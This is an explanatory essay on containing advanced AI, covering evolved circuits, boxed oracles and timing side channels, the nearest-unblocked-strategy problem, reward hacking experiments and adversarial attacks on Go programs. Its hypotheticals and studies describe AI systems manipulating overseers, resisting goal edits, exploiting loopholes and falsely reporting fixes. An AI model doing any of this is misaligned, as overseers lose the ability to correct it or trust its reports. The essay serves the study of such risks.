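The idea that a circuit might act as a radio comes from a laboratory experiment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor that releases its charge through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without any.

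He plugged ten transistors into a board of electronic switches that a computer could open and close to connect the transistors in different ways. An evolutionary algorithm generated wirings, tested and scored each one on the real board, and combined and altered the best to make the next generation. The target was 25,000 cycles per second.

The score rewarded a steady output near that frequency. But ten transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, and Layzell's preliminary trials failed because the algorithm had nothing to improve. So he also gave credit for the strength of the output signal, even if the signal was only noise.

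Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. Their output on an oscilloscope was weak, and its frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and that the signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The circuit board's printed metal tracks served as an aerial.

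Layzell scored the circuits on the assumption that any oscillating signal at the output would come from the circuit itself. The tracks and switches were supposed to serve only as wiring, and the computers were not supposed to be part of the circuit. He had expected that circuits might pick up hum from the British mains supply, at 50 cycles per second, so he gave no credit for frequencies of 60 cycles per second or less. He took no such precaution against signals from the computers.

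Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used the instrument as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Nothing in this apparatus was intelligent, and physicists had understood radio waves for about a century. Bird and Layzell could also explain the result once they investigated it. The episode is good evidence that a blind search can find options outside its designer's description of the system. It is weaker evidence about dangerous strategies, because the circuits only amplified interference, while the imaginary tic-tac-toe program would have to transmit, break into a network and hire an assailant.

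Bird and Layzell argue that an experiment like this is practically impossible to reproduce in simulation, because whoever writes the simulation decides in advance which influences can reach the circuit. If the program contains no equation for radio waves, no simulated circuit can receive any. A simulation of the successful oscillators failed to oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected in the real hardware.

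### Strategies we would not recognise

Bird and Layzell understood the radio once they had found it. With a *strongly* uncontainable agent, even seeing the strategy in advance would not help, just as seeing a blueprint for an air conditioner would not have helped the 11th-century householder. In an air conditioner, an electric motor compresses a vapour, which heats it. The vapour loses that heat outdoors, then becomes cold when the pressure drops again. Nobody in the 11th century knew how pressure affects temperature or how electricity could drive a compressor, so even someone who came up with the exact blueprint by luck would have seen no use for it.

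This matters to anyone who hopes to review an AI system's plans before it carries them out. An engineer who examined the evolved radio might well have noticed the aerial. An 11th-century reviewer would have approved the air conditioner as a harmless box, along with a weapon that worked on equally unfamiliar principles. Reviewers could reject every plan whose workings they don't understand, but they would then reject useful plans as well. Arbital notes that the air conditioner example assumes nobody runs the machine or explains it. A trial run, though a good test of a cooling device, is a poor way to test a plan that might be catastrophic the first time.

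No agent is strongly uncontainable in every domain, since we understand all the strategies in tic-tac-toe when it is treated purely as a set of rules. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect strong uncontainability in some other domains. The first is that they contain mechanisms we haven't mapped. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and the ways people have found to exploit it often came as a surprise. The second is that people in the distant past could not have anticipated modern methods, even though they belonged to the same species as we do, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

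People understand other domains very well. A chemist can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent won't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. That would require changing the nucleus, since lead has 82 protons and gold has 79, and chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around it. The chemist doesn't need to think of every possible recipe to know this. Yudkowsky also mentions the apparent absence of alien visitors as weak evidence against a trick for travelling faster than light, since such a trick would make their absence even harder to explain.

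The historical argument is less persuasive about chemistry than about people, because modern chemists have a very precise, tested theory of what lead and gold are made of, which an 11th-century alchemist lacked. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a clever enough speaker could persuade people to do. A strategy can also be surprising without involving new physics, as the evolved radio was, so confidence in known physical laws does not rule out such surprises.

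### One chance in three

Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all we know. This is rather vague, so he proposes a working version on Arbital: we should assign a probability of at least one third to a superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only proves mathematical statements.

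He chose this figure rather than calculating it, as a way to interpret "almost all" and "might be" in an entry that he left unfinished. The claim is weaker than "almost all" suggests, since someone who thought a particular superintelligence was two-thirds likely to be containable could accept it. The one in three chance is of ordinary uncontainability, not of strategies that we couldn't even recognise. Still, an engineer who thought there was a one in three chance that a list of hazards was based on a false picture of the machine's options would be foolish to rely on the list alone.

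The exception is the last stage of an imaginary argument about an AI system that only answers questions. Suppose we seal the system in a chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth. It might still manipulate the people who read its answers. If we limit each answer to a few bits, it could send extra information through the timing of its answers. If we also control the timing and ask only which of two policies is better, it could recommend the one more likely to put a hostile AI system in charge.

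In the final design, people choose a mathematical statement beforehand, and the system tries to prove it from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation for modern mathematics. Only a checking program reads the proof, and it reports 1 if the proof is valid or 0 if it isn't. A charge of thermite then destroys the checker. If the axioms are sound and the checker works, the system cannot get a 1 for a false statement, however clever it is. At worst, it can withhold a proof it could have supplied.

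Yudkowsky thinks this might work but would do little to make the world safe. He guesses that such a machine could have advanced some branches of mathematics by decades but his own research by only a week or a month, because his colleagues spend most of their effort finding the right theorems to prove. If they let the system suggest theorems, it would again have a wide range of ways to influence them. He may be underrating the machine, because people can also state "This program never sends data to an outside address" precisely in advance, at least for some programs, and reliable confirmation that it is true would be useful.

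### Limits that need no list

The checkers strategy and the proof machine suggest a general reply to the argument from unimagined options. People don't have to list an agent's strategies if they can find a limit that applies to all of them. The limit might come from the laws of physics, the agent's resources, or a restriction on what it can send out.

A restricted output is the easiest of these to analyse. A channel that carries *n* bits can deliver at most 2^*n* different messages. With one bit there are two, so people can decide beforehand what they would do after each answer, and not ask the question if either course would be dangerous. They don't need to know why the system answers as it does. Checking all 1,024 possible ten-bit messages would be tedious but manageable. A paragraph of ordinary text has far too many possible messages to check.

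Now suppose that the operators of the one-bit system have forgotten about timing, and that someone outside can distinguish 1,000 different moments at which the answer might arrive. The system then has 2,000 distinguishable outputs, equivalent to about 11 bits. The formula is still correct, but the operators have put the wrong number into it. They can repair this particular mistake by releasing every answer at a fixed time, if they think of it. (Computer security researchers call unintended signals of this sort side channels.)

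A limit of this kind covers unlisted options only if the description of the system is complete. Layzell's description of his circuit, for example, left out the aerial. Running an AI system inside a simulation doesn't remove the problem, because the simulation runs on a real computer, which uses power, gives off heat and sits in a room with other equipment.

Planners who list a system's parts and connections instead of its dangers may still miss some, but this list is usually easier to write. Engineers build the machine and can remove parts they don't understand, whereas nobody designs the set of ideas a superintelligence might have. A missing connection also matters only if the system can use it. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but Arbital doubts that an AI system could isolate an effect of this pull that it could control.

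Some limits can also be applied with a much less complete description of the system than others. A system can't get around energy conservation by using a part its engineers overlooked, because the law applies to every part. But this limit permits nearly everything people worry about, since a message that persuades someone to do something terrible takes very little energy to send. A spending limit is more restrictive, but it fails if the system can earn, borrow or steal money that the planners didn't count. Even the rule about lead and gold holds only for chemical reagents, since physicists have turned minute quantities of lead into gold in particle accelerators.

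Yudkowsky asks what probability anyone could reasonably give, under optimal conditions, to having really contained an AI system in a sealed computing environment with no rich output channel. He asks whether it is more like 20 percent or 80 percent, but doesn't choose.

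## Does forbidding a bad strategy lead to a similar one?

When people cannot limit what a system can do, they can still forbid the bad plans they catch it making. Yudkowsky expects this to fail in a predictable way, with the system switching to the most similar plan that the prohibition does not cover. He calls this plan the nearest unblocked strategy.

### How a patch moves the problem

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a loop. An agent picks the available option that scores highest on some measure U. People hate that option, X, so they write a penalty P meant to cover everything objectionable about X and subtract it from the score. The agent behaves well for a while. Then it becomes more capable, thinks of new options, and picks a new highest-scoring one that falls just outside what P covers. People write another penalty, and the loop repeats.

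Yudkowsky's example is an AI system whose goal is human happiness. It begins by organising files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the rubbish. As it learns more about the world, it works out that heroin would produce more happiness. The table shows three rounds with invented scores. After each round, the programmers catch the plan in time and deduct 100 points from its score, the penalty Yudkowsky uses. A dash means the system has not yet found the option.

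| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes, take out the rubbish | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Give people heroin | **80** | −20 | −20 |
| Give people cocaine | – | **75** | −25 |
| Invent a drug that is on no list and give people that | – | – | **70** |

Between rounds, with heroin at −20, the jokes are the best option left, so anyone who tested the system would report that the patch had worked. But the jokes score only 10, far below 80, and any option the system discovers between those scores will beat them. Other drugs are likely to fall in that range because they produce pleasure in much the same direct way as heroin.

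In the full story, the programmers stop naming substances and forbid the system from forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. It considers building a separate machine to administer the heroin, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. The programmers forbid each in turn, while trying to word the rules so that the system won't shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals. Once the system is capable enough to stop them from editing its goals, it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates and look after their twitching bodies.

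The programmers never foresee the next method, but by the third round they could foresee the kind of harm, since every plan involves drugging people into bliss. The hard part is writing a prohibition general enough to cover all such methods while still permitting ordinary medicine.

### When patches should work

Yudkowsky gives three conditions for expecting this pattern, so there are three ways for a patch to succeed.

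Forbidding a bad strategy leads to a similar one only if the agent is searching for something that meets a criterion. If a vending machine dispenses heroin because somebody loaded the wrong drawer, emptying the drawer fixes the problem, since the machine isn't searching for another way to make the customer happy.

The domain also has to be rich enough that people cannot check every option close to the forbidden one. Suppose we treat tic-tac-toe purely as a set of rules and forbid a program to play in the centre square. We can check that none of the other eight squares works almost like the centre while escaping our definition of it. But nobody can check every chemical that resembles heroin.

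Finally, the pattern depends on people being unable to specify exactly what they want. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, so programmers don't have to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning, even though nobody can define a good move in general. But an exact goal may not help if the program pursues it badly. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid this, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons.

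He expects the last condition to hold for most of what people care about. For example, "poisonous" is a single word, but it describes a set of molecules with an extremely complicated boundary. If a system fully shared our concept of a bad outcome, we could tell it to make people happy without doing anything bad, and that would cover every case. But a few examples of bad outcomes are unlikely to convey the whole concept.

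### Warships and designer drugs

In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a fleet designed with his program Eurisko in a tournament of the wargame Traveller. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships, and the rules filled more than a hundred pages. According to *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous weapon. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It also included a tiny boat that was almost impossible to hit. If the fleet was losing, the boat could hold the front line alone while every other ship withdrew for repairs.

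Eurisko won, and the directors changed the rules. They prohibited repairs, which made the boat nearly useless. They also slowed a manoeuvre that instantly swapped damaged ships at the front with fresh warships that were officially fuel carriers. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new design was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet. This is quite similar to the restricted manoeuvre, since both remove damaged ships from the fighting.

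The new fleet won again in 1982, but as a whole it was nearly the opposite of the old one. Its ships were mostly very fast and completely unarmoured. The word "nearest" is therefore a little misleading, because an agent that maximises a score will take the best option left, however little it resembles the last one. Someone watching for variations on the armoured fleet would have been watching for the wrong thing. Eurisko also had help from Lenat, who reviewed its results about every 12 hours of running time, discarded rules of thumb he thought were bad, and gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win.

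Drug laws provide a much larger example, with human chemists and dealers looking for the loopholes. The *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), counts 50 new psychoactive substances that countries reported for the first time in 2025, about one a week. This brought the total that EUDA monitors to 1,050. One well-known product, HHC, is a chemically modified relative of the active compounds in cannabis, and sellers marketed it as a legal alternative to cannabis. It came under international control in December 2025, and similar compounds are already on sale as replacements. Laboratories had identified 40 of these semi-synthetic products in Europe by the end of 2025, only three years after the first reports.

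Governments have also banned whole classes of substances. In July 2021, China, a major source of these drugs, imposed such a ban on synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis. Supplies to Europe fell, and the compounds that had dominated the market became much scarcer. EUDA credits legal controls in Europe and elsewhere with reducing the number of new substances that appear each year, especially among the synthetic cannabinoids and fentanyl derivatives they targeted. Broad bans therefore seem to work better than lists of individual chemicals.

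They have not ended the trade, though. Some producers appear to have got around the ban by moving from China to Europe instead of changing the molecule. Cannabinoids of all types still made up 27 of the 50 new substances in 2025. In 2024, the latest year with full figures, European authorities reported 55 tonnes of new psychoactive substances seized or imported, the fifth record in a row. More active policing could explain part of that rise, but the rise still shows why the number of new molecules is a poor measure of whether prohibition has worked.

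### Would anyone build a system this way?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky on the same Arbital page. He agreed with most of the argument but took it as a reason to avoid building AI systems that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. A system that maximises X, with an improvised penalty for some bad solutions, looked "totally doomed" to him. He thought such a design would fail for many other reasons too, and that anyone was unlikely to build it. He suggested that AI researchers who dismiss the problem may simply mean that advanced systems won't work like this.

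Christiano proposed agents that choose actions an overseer would approve of, instead of actions that bring about a fixed goal. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He bet that Christiano's agents would also turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the design. He has a point, because a system that searches a huge range of actions for the one with the highest predicted approval will tend to find actions whose approval it has overestimated.

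Christiano was right that developers would not build leading AI systems around a formula for human happiness. But they do train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores on a set of tasks. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Maco-RL* (2026), for example, models that were supposed to write software found finished answers in the project's history, in leftover build files and in a parallel folder. The developers removed all of these. Training in this way is quite like maximising a score and adding patches, although the patches apply to the training rather than to an explicit goal inside the finished model.

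### Learning from the pattern of patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested that a system could learn what its patches have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the owner extends the ban each time. Armstrong proposed giving the robot the whole series of patches so that it could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. He hoped that, with enough varied examples, a system might infer rules nobody had written, such as one against imprisoning small children. But he worried that it might instead learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

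The vase example is favourable because the intended rule is simpler than the list of colours. In other cases the unintended rule may be simpler. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for good work, "get the button pressed" is a much shorter summary of the evidence than a description of what that person considers good work.

Language models already do much of what Armstrong wanted. They learn broad categories such as "harmful" from human writing, and a model that has learned not to give people heroin is unlikely to treat cocaine as an unrelated case. The early rounds of the happiness story are therefore much less plausible for these models than for a system with a literal list of banned drugs.

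A broad category may still have errors at its boundary, though, and a search for high scores will find them. Suppose that 1,000 harmful plans would each score higher than any harmless plan, and that a model correctly classifies 990 of them as harmful. If it were given one of these plans at random, it would have a 99 percent chance of rejecting it. But if it searched all plans for the highest-scoring one it classified as harmless, it would always choose one of the ten it had misclassified.

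### Patching loopholes while training continues

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested language models in a loop much like Yudkowsky's. They built 72 simulated settings governed by rules. For 32 of these, they used real regulations but removed later amendments that had closed loopholes. In one setting, a model earned points for getting a traveller to a destination cheaply under an airline's conditions. The model wrote a plan, and a second model simulated what would happen and scored it. After each round, the researchers' program turned every successful loophole into a written patch and added it to the rules. Training then continued, and plans that violated a patch earned nothing.

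Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but in the historical settings it found ones corresponding to 61 percent of the real amendments. A copy that also saw a growing list of patches, but received no further training, found 43 percent. When the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five settings, the highest scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many later plans used the same underlying trick as earlier ones, changed to comply with the wording of the patches. Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times larger delayed the first success but had little effect on the share of historical loopholes the model found.

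The patches often addressed the form of a plan rather than the reason it earned reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between changing what an agent is rewarded for and closing gaps in its environment. If developers only close gaps, the agent still has the same incentive to look for another.

The experiment also gives some evidence about broad categories such as exploitation. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was to maximise a score. When the trained model reviewed the loopholes it had found, it recognised 37 percent of them as exploitative, so its concept of exploitation was some help but missed most cases.

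These were simulations, and a language model judged which loopholes matched real ones, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases. The trained model had probably read about some of the historical loopholes, which were public. In the setting based on American drug patents, the patches followed the order of real reforms, from a 2003 law to a 2013 Supreme Court decision and then bills that Congress has not passed. This might mean that the next loophole is fairly predictable, or that the model had read the history. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of how much damage it would do.

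Patches can also work well. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tighter test environments cut AI agents' exploit rate from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The result does not show what would happen if the agents continued training in the tighter environments, which is when Yudkowsky would expect new exploits to appear.

Developers can also look for the next exploit themselves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent that searched the training environments for exploits. It found many that the existing clean-up had missed, and the developers continued until it could find no more. This is a sensible precaution, but a more capable model might find exploits that the agent could not. Developers also need to check that their repairs work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL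 Training Environments* (2026), an AI judge reported that seven exploitable programming tasks had been fixed, but when the researchers ran the exploits against the new tests, only one repair worked.

### Permitting instead of forbidding

Arbital recommends replacing the blocklist, which permits everything that people have not forbidden, with an allowlist. The system could then choose only from cautious categories of strategies and goals that people had actively permitted. If the happiness system could only organise files, tell jokes and take out rubbish, it could not give anyone heroin, invent a new drug or alter anybody's brain, even if its programmers had never imagined these options.

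But an allowlist also blocks useful actions that nobody anticipated. The restricted happiness system could not call a doctor if it noticed that a landlady was ill, or develop a new treatment for depression. This problem grows as the system becomes more capable, because more of its useful ideas will be ones that nobody thought to permit. People could review new proposals and gradually extend the list, as regulators do with medicines, but the system would often have to wait for a review before acting on a good idea.

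The entries on an allowlist also have to be narrow. "Make people laugh" would permit tickling them against their will, and a system searching for the most laughter might well choose that. "Read aloud from this joke book" is much safer, but a system that can do only this is not very useful.

Even narrow permissions can combine to allow harm. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent's plan may be harmful even though each of its steps is permissible. For example, a system with permission to trade shares and write press releases could buy a company's shares, publish misleading good news about the company, and sell at a profit. To prevent this, people would have to approve whole plans and not just individual steps, so the system could do even less useful work on its own.

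## What do superhuman game programs show about surprise?

Most of the smarter agents discussed so far have been imaginary, but people have played chess and Go against much stronger programs for years and recorded the moves. These records show how often the programs surprise experts and whether the experts can make sense of the surprising moves later.

### Two moves that nobody expected

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They try to enclose territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. According to Google DeepMind's website, AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, one that suggested moves and one that predicted the winner. The developers first trained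 the program on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself.

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Go teachers usually recommend the third or fourth line in such positions, because pressing down from the fifth lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's diary of the match, records that the program's creative moves surprised the expert commentators. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, said that no experienced human would have played move 37. Google Arts & Culture quotes him as saying that the program calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it.

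That figure is a forecast of what a human would do. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a person who knew nothing about Go and picked an empty point at random would have been roughly 30 times more likely than an expert to play there. Anybody watching could have listed the move among the legal options, but the experts were wrong about how good it was.

Fan Hui later said that AlphaGo's decisions were free of the tradition, theory and teaching of human play. This is only partly right, because AlphaGo first studied human games, which is how it could estimate that a human was unlikely to play the move. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, describes how the search could choose it anyway. The move's estimated value must have been high enough to outweigh that low probability. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him that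 the program was creative.

Two games later, Lee played a surprising move of his own. He had already lost the match and was behind in this game when he played move 78 in the middle of the board. AlphaGo responded badly and eventually resigned. According to Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*, the program had also estimated only a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose this move. A very improbable move is therefore not a sign of superhuman intelligence, and a weaker player can surprise a stronger one.

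AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one, which also surprised many experts. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work on checkers, expected Lee Sedol to win, and Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation thought the chances were equal. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, says the victory came a decade before many experts had thought possible. As with Deep Blue in 1997, many had misjudged the program's strength. Once people knew how strong these programs were, the winner of an ordinary game between a human and a top program was no longer in doubt.

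### What players learned from the programs

If AlphaGo's moves had been beyond human understanding, people could have copied a few of them but would not have become better players. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested for improvement using 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. They scored each move with KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo estimated the chance of winning after its own preferred move and after the human's move. The smaller the difference, the better the human's score.

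The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo and similar programs appeared. Professionals also began to depart earlier in the game from recorded sequences of moves. Before AlphaGo, moves that departed from the record left players with winning chances about 0.6 of a percentage point lower than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was less than 0.1 of a point.

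Players had not simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99 percent of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised the right answers. But the timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, or that it came from trying new moves. KataGo was also an imperfect measure of move quality, because many players had trained with programs like it and might have picked up its errors along with its good moves. The effect on openings may not have lasted. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that superhuman AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption when set against four centuries of recorded Go.

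DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts inside its network. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, adds that AlphaZero rediscovered openings people had played for centuries. It claims that experts can follow most of the program's moves, and many of the strange ones after playing through a few variations.

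In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched the network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero solve new positions, and if it fit AlphaZero's games better than games between human grandmasters.

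Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, which nobody had described to them in words.

Together, the players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. One player improved from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

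In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the shelter around the enemy king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. That small weakness let White later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. The grandmaster had missed this but called it clever once he saw it.

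Schut and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept. It tested only four grandmasters, it had no comparison group, and the lesson may simply have encouraged them to look for stranger moves. The test of teachability had also removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. People might have understood many of the removed concepts, but an experiment on the rest cannot show that people can learn all of AlphaZero's concepts.

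Even after the lesson, the grandmasters missed about half of AlphaZero's moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that they often mentioned the right move in their notes but then played a different one. Similarly, experts could see move 37 but would have dismissed it.

### How a poor player beats KataGo

Programs much stronger than any human can still lose to very bad play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network without limit, but had no access to the network's weights.

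The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't fall until one move before it loses the stones. The attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Amateurs can beat the attacker because it plays ordinary Go badly.

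People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his own games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other top programs.

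KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly by training new attackers against each. The table gives the results for games in which the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

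| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo's added training on known attacks, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

These three attackers all used a version of the ring. The versions differ only slightly to a human, and a novice can easily learn to defend against all of them, but the programs did not generalise from one to the next. A fourth attacker used a new strategy. It got KataGo to give away two stones, then used the rule against repeating a position to prevent KataGo from recovering. This worked in 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but much less often when it examined more.

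Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but none of their defences stopped an attacker that could adapt. After seeing the first ring, a developer could reasonably have predicted more rings, but not their shape. The developer would have had no reason to expect the trick with two stones from seeing the ring.

Superhuman ability in a field does not make a system unbeatable, which is good news for someone worried about a hostile AI system. But people had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Finding it took a specially trained program and a great many practice games. Developers could search their own systems for such weaknesses in advance, but they could not count on discovering one during a real conflict.

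### Starting without a queen

A human can also beat a superhuman program by starting with more pieces. An amateur who estimated his Elo chess rating at about 1,100 tried this against Stockfish, which is rated around 3,500. Without the handicap, he would have had almost no chance.

| What Stockfish played without | The amateur's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won nine of ten games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
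| One rook | Won once in about 50 games |
| One knight | Lost every game he tried |

These were casual games by one person, but the pattern makes sense. Players conventionally count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, and a bishop or knight as three. With an extra queen, the amateur began with 39 points against 30. He swapped pieces of equal value whenever he could. Once the bishops and knights were gone, he had 27 points against 18, a proportionally much larger advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped him less because rooks start in the corners and usually come into play late, and by then Stockfish had won back most of its deficit.

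One player fell for Stockfish's tricks many times in games he won against it. He didn't need to foresee its moves, because he could lose something to each surprise and still win.

Better players need a smaller handicap against top programs. A grandmaster reportedly scored 80 percent against Komodo, another top program, when it played without a knight. But in 2020 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, while two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*.

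It is hard to calculate in advance how large a handicap is enough. The Effective Altruism Forum essay estimates that removing AlphaZero's queen would reduce its rating from about 3,500 to 1,500, so that a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. Under the Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 99.7 percent for a difference of 1,000. By the same estimate, a player rated 1,100 should score only about 9 percent against a program without its queen, but the amateur won 90 percent against Stockfish, so the estimate understated his chances. It could overstate a human's chances against a program trained to set traps for human opponents, since Stockfish normally assumes that its opponent will find the best reply.

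Stockfish also misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. One kind is the fortress, in which the side with fewer pieces has arranged them so that the other side cannot break through. In the essay on Stockfish's example, White's extra rooks are useless and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Commenters replied that fortresses are rare and that the developers could probably fix the problem if they accepted a slightly weaker engine overall. The essay concludes that an AI system could likewise have obvious gaps in its abilities and still defeat people in a struggle for control.

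### What carries over to AI hazards

The games support Vinge's principle as a claim about acts, since even world champions could not reliably predict AlphaZero's moves. But its methods included many familiar ideas, and people could learn from much of what was unfamiliar. On the whole, its best moves made sense to people, which is evidence against strong cognitive uncontainability in chess and Go.

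But most of that understanding came afterwards. Fan Hui explained move 37 once he had seen it, and a Go player who loses to a surprising move can study it and play again the next day. People would need to recognise a catastrophic plan before the system carried it out. The experiment with grandmasters is closer to this, because they examined AlphaZero's plans on paper. But they could also see from AlphaZero's calculations how each plan would unfold, under rules they already knew.

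Games can't show whether people can foresee new *kinds* of harm. The rules of chess allow only a win, a loss or a draw, and everyone knows this before the first move, so no program could surprise its opponent with a fourth result. The real world has no rules that list every possible outcome, so the lack of such surprises in chess doesn't show that people will foresee the kinds of harm an AI system might cause.

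Fixed rules can also make superhuman programs look more formidable than similar systems would be outside games. AlphaZero could play millions of practice games against itself because the rules determined exactly what each move would do. An AI system planning to manipulate a government would have no such simulator, and would have to learn partly from slow experiments that people might notice. A chess player also has to start with equal pieces and let the opponent move, whereas developers who still control an AI system can restrict its resources before it starts, inspect its plans, or refuse to let it continue.

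## How does computer security cope with attacks outside its threat models?

Unlike a chess player, someone breaking into a computer doesn't have to follow a fixed set of rules. Security engineers have spent decades writing threat models, which describe what attackers might do, and attackers have repeatedly used methods the models left out. The field therefore has a long record of how threat models fail and which defences still work when they do.

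### Listing the threats to a small clinic

Many engineers start from a checklist called STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat, which the table applies to an imaginary clinic whose patients read their test results on a website.

| Kind of threat | What it could mean for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as somebody else) | A stranger logs in with a patient's password |
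| Tampering | An intruder changes a blood test result |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A doctor alters a record and denies it, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | A stranger reads a patient's results |
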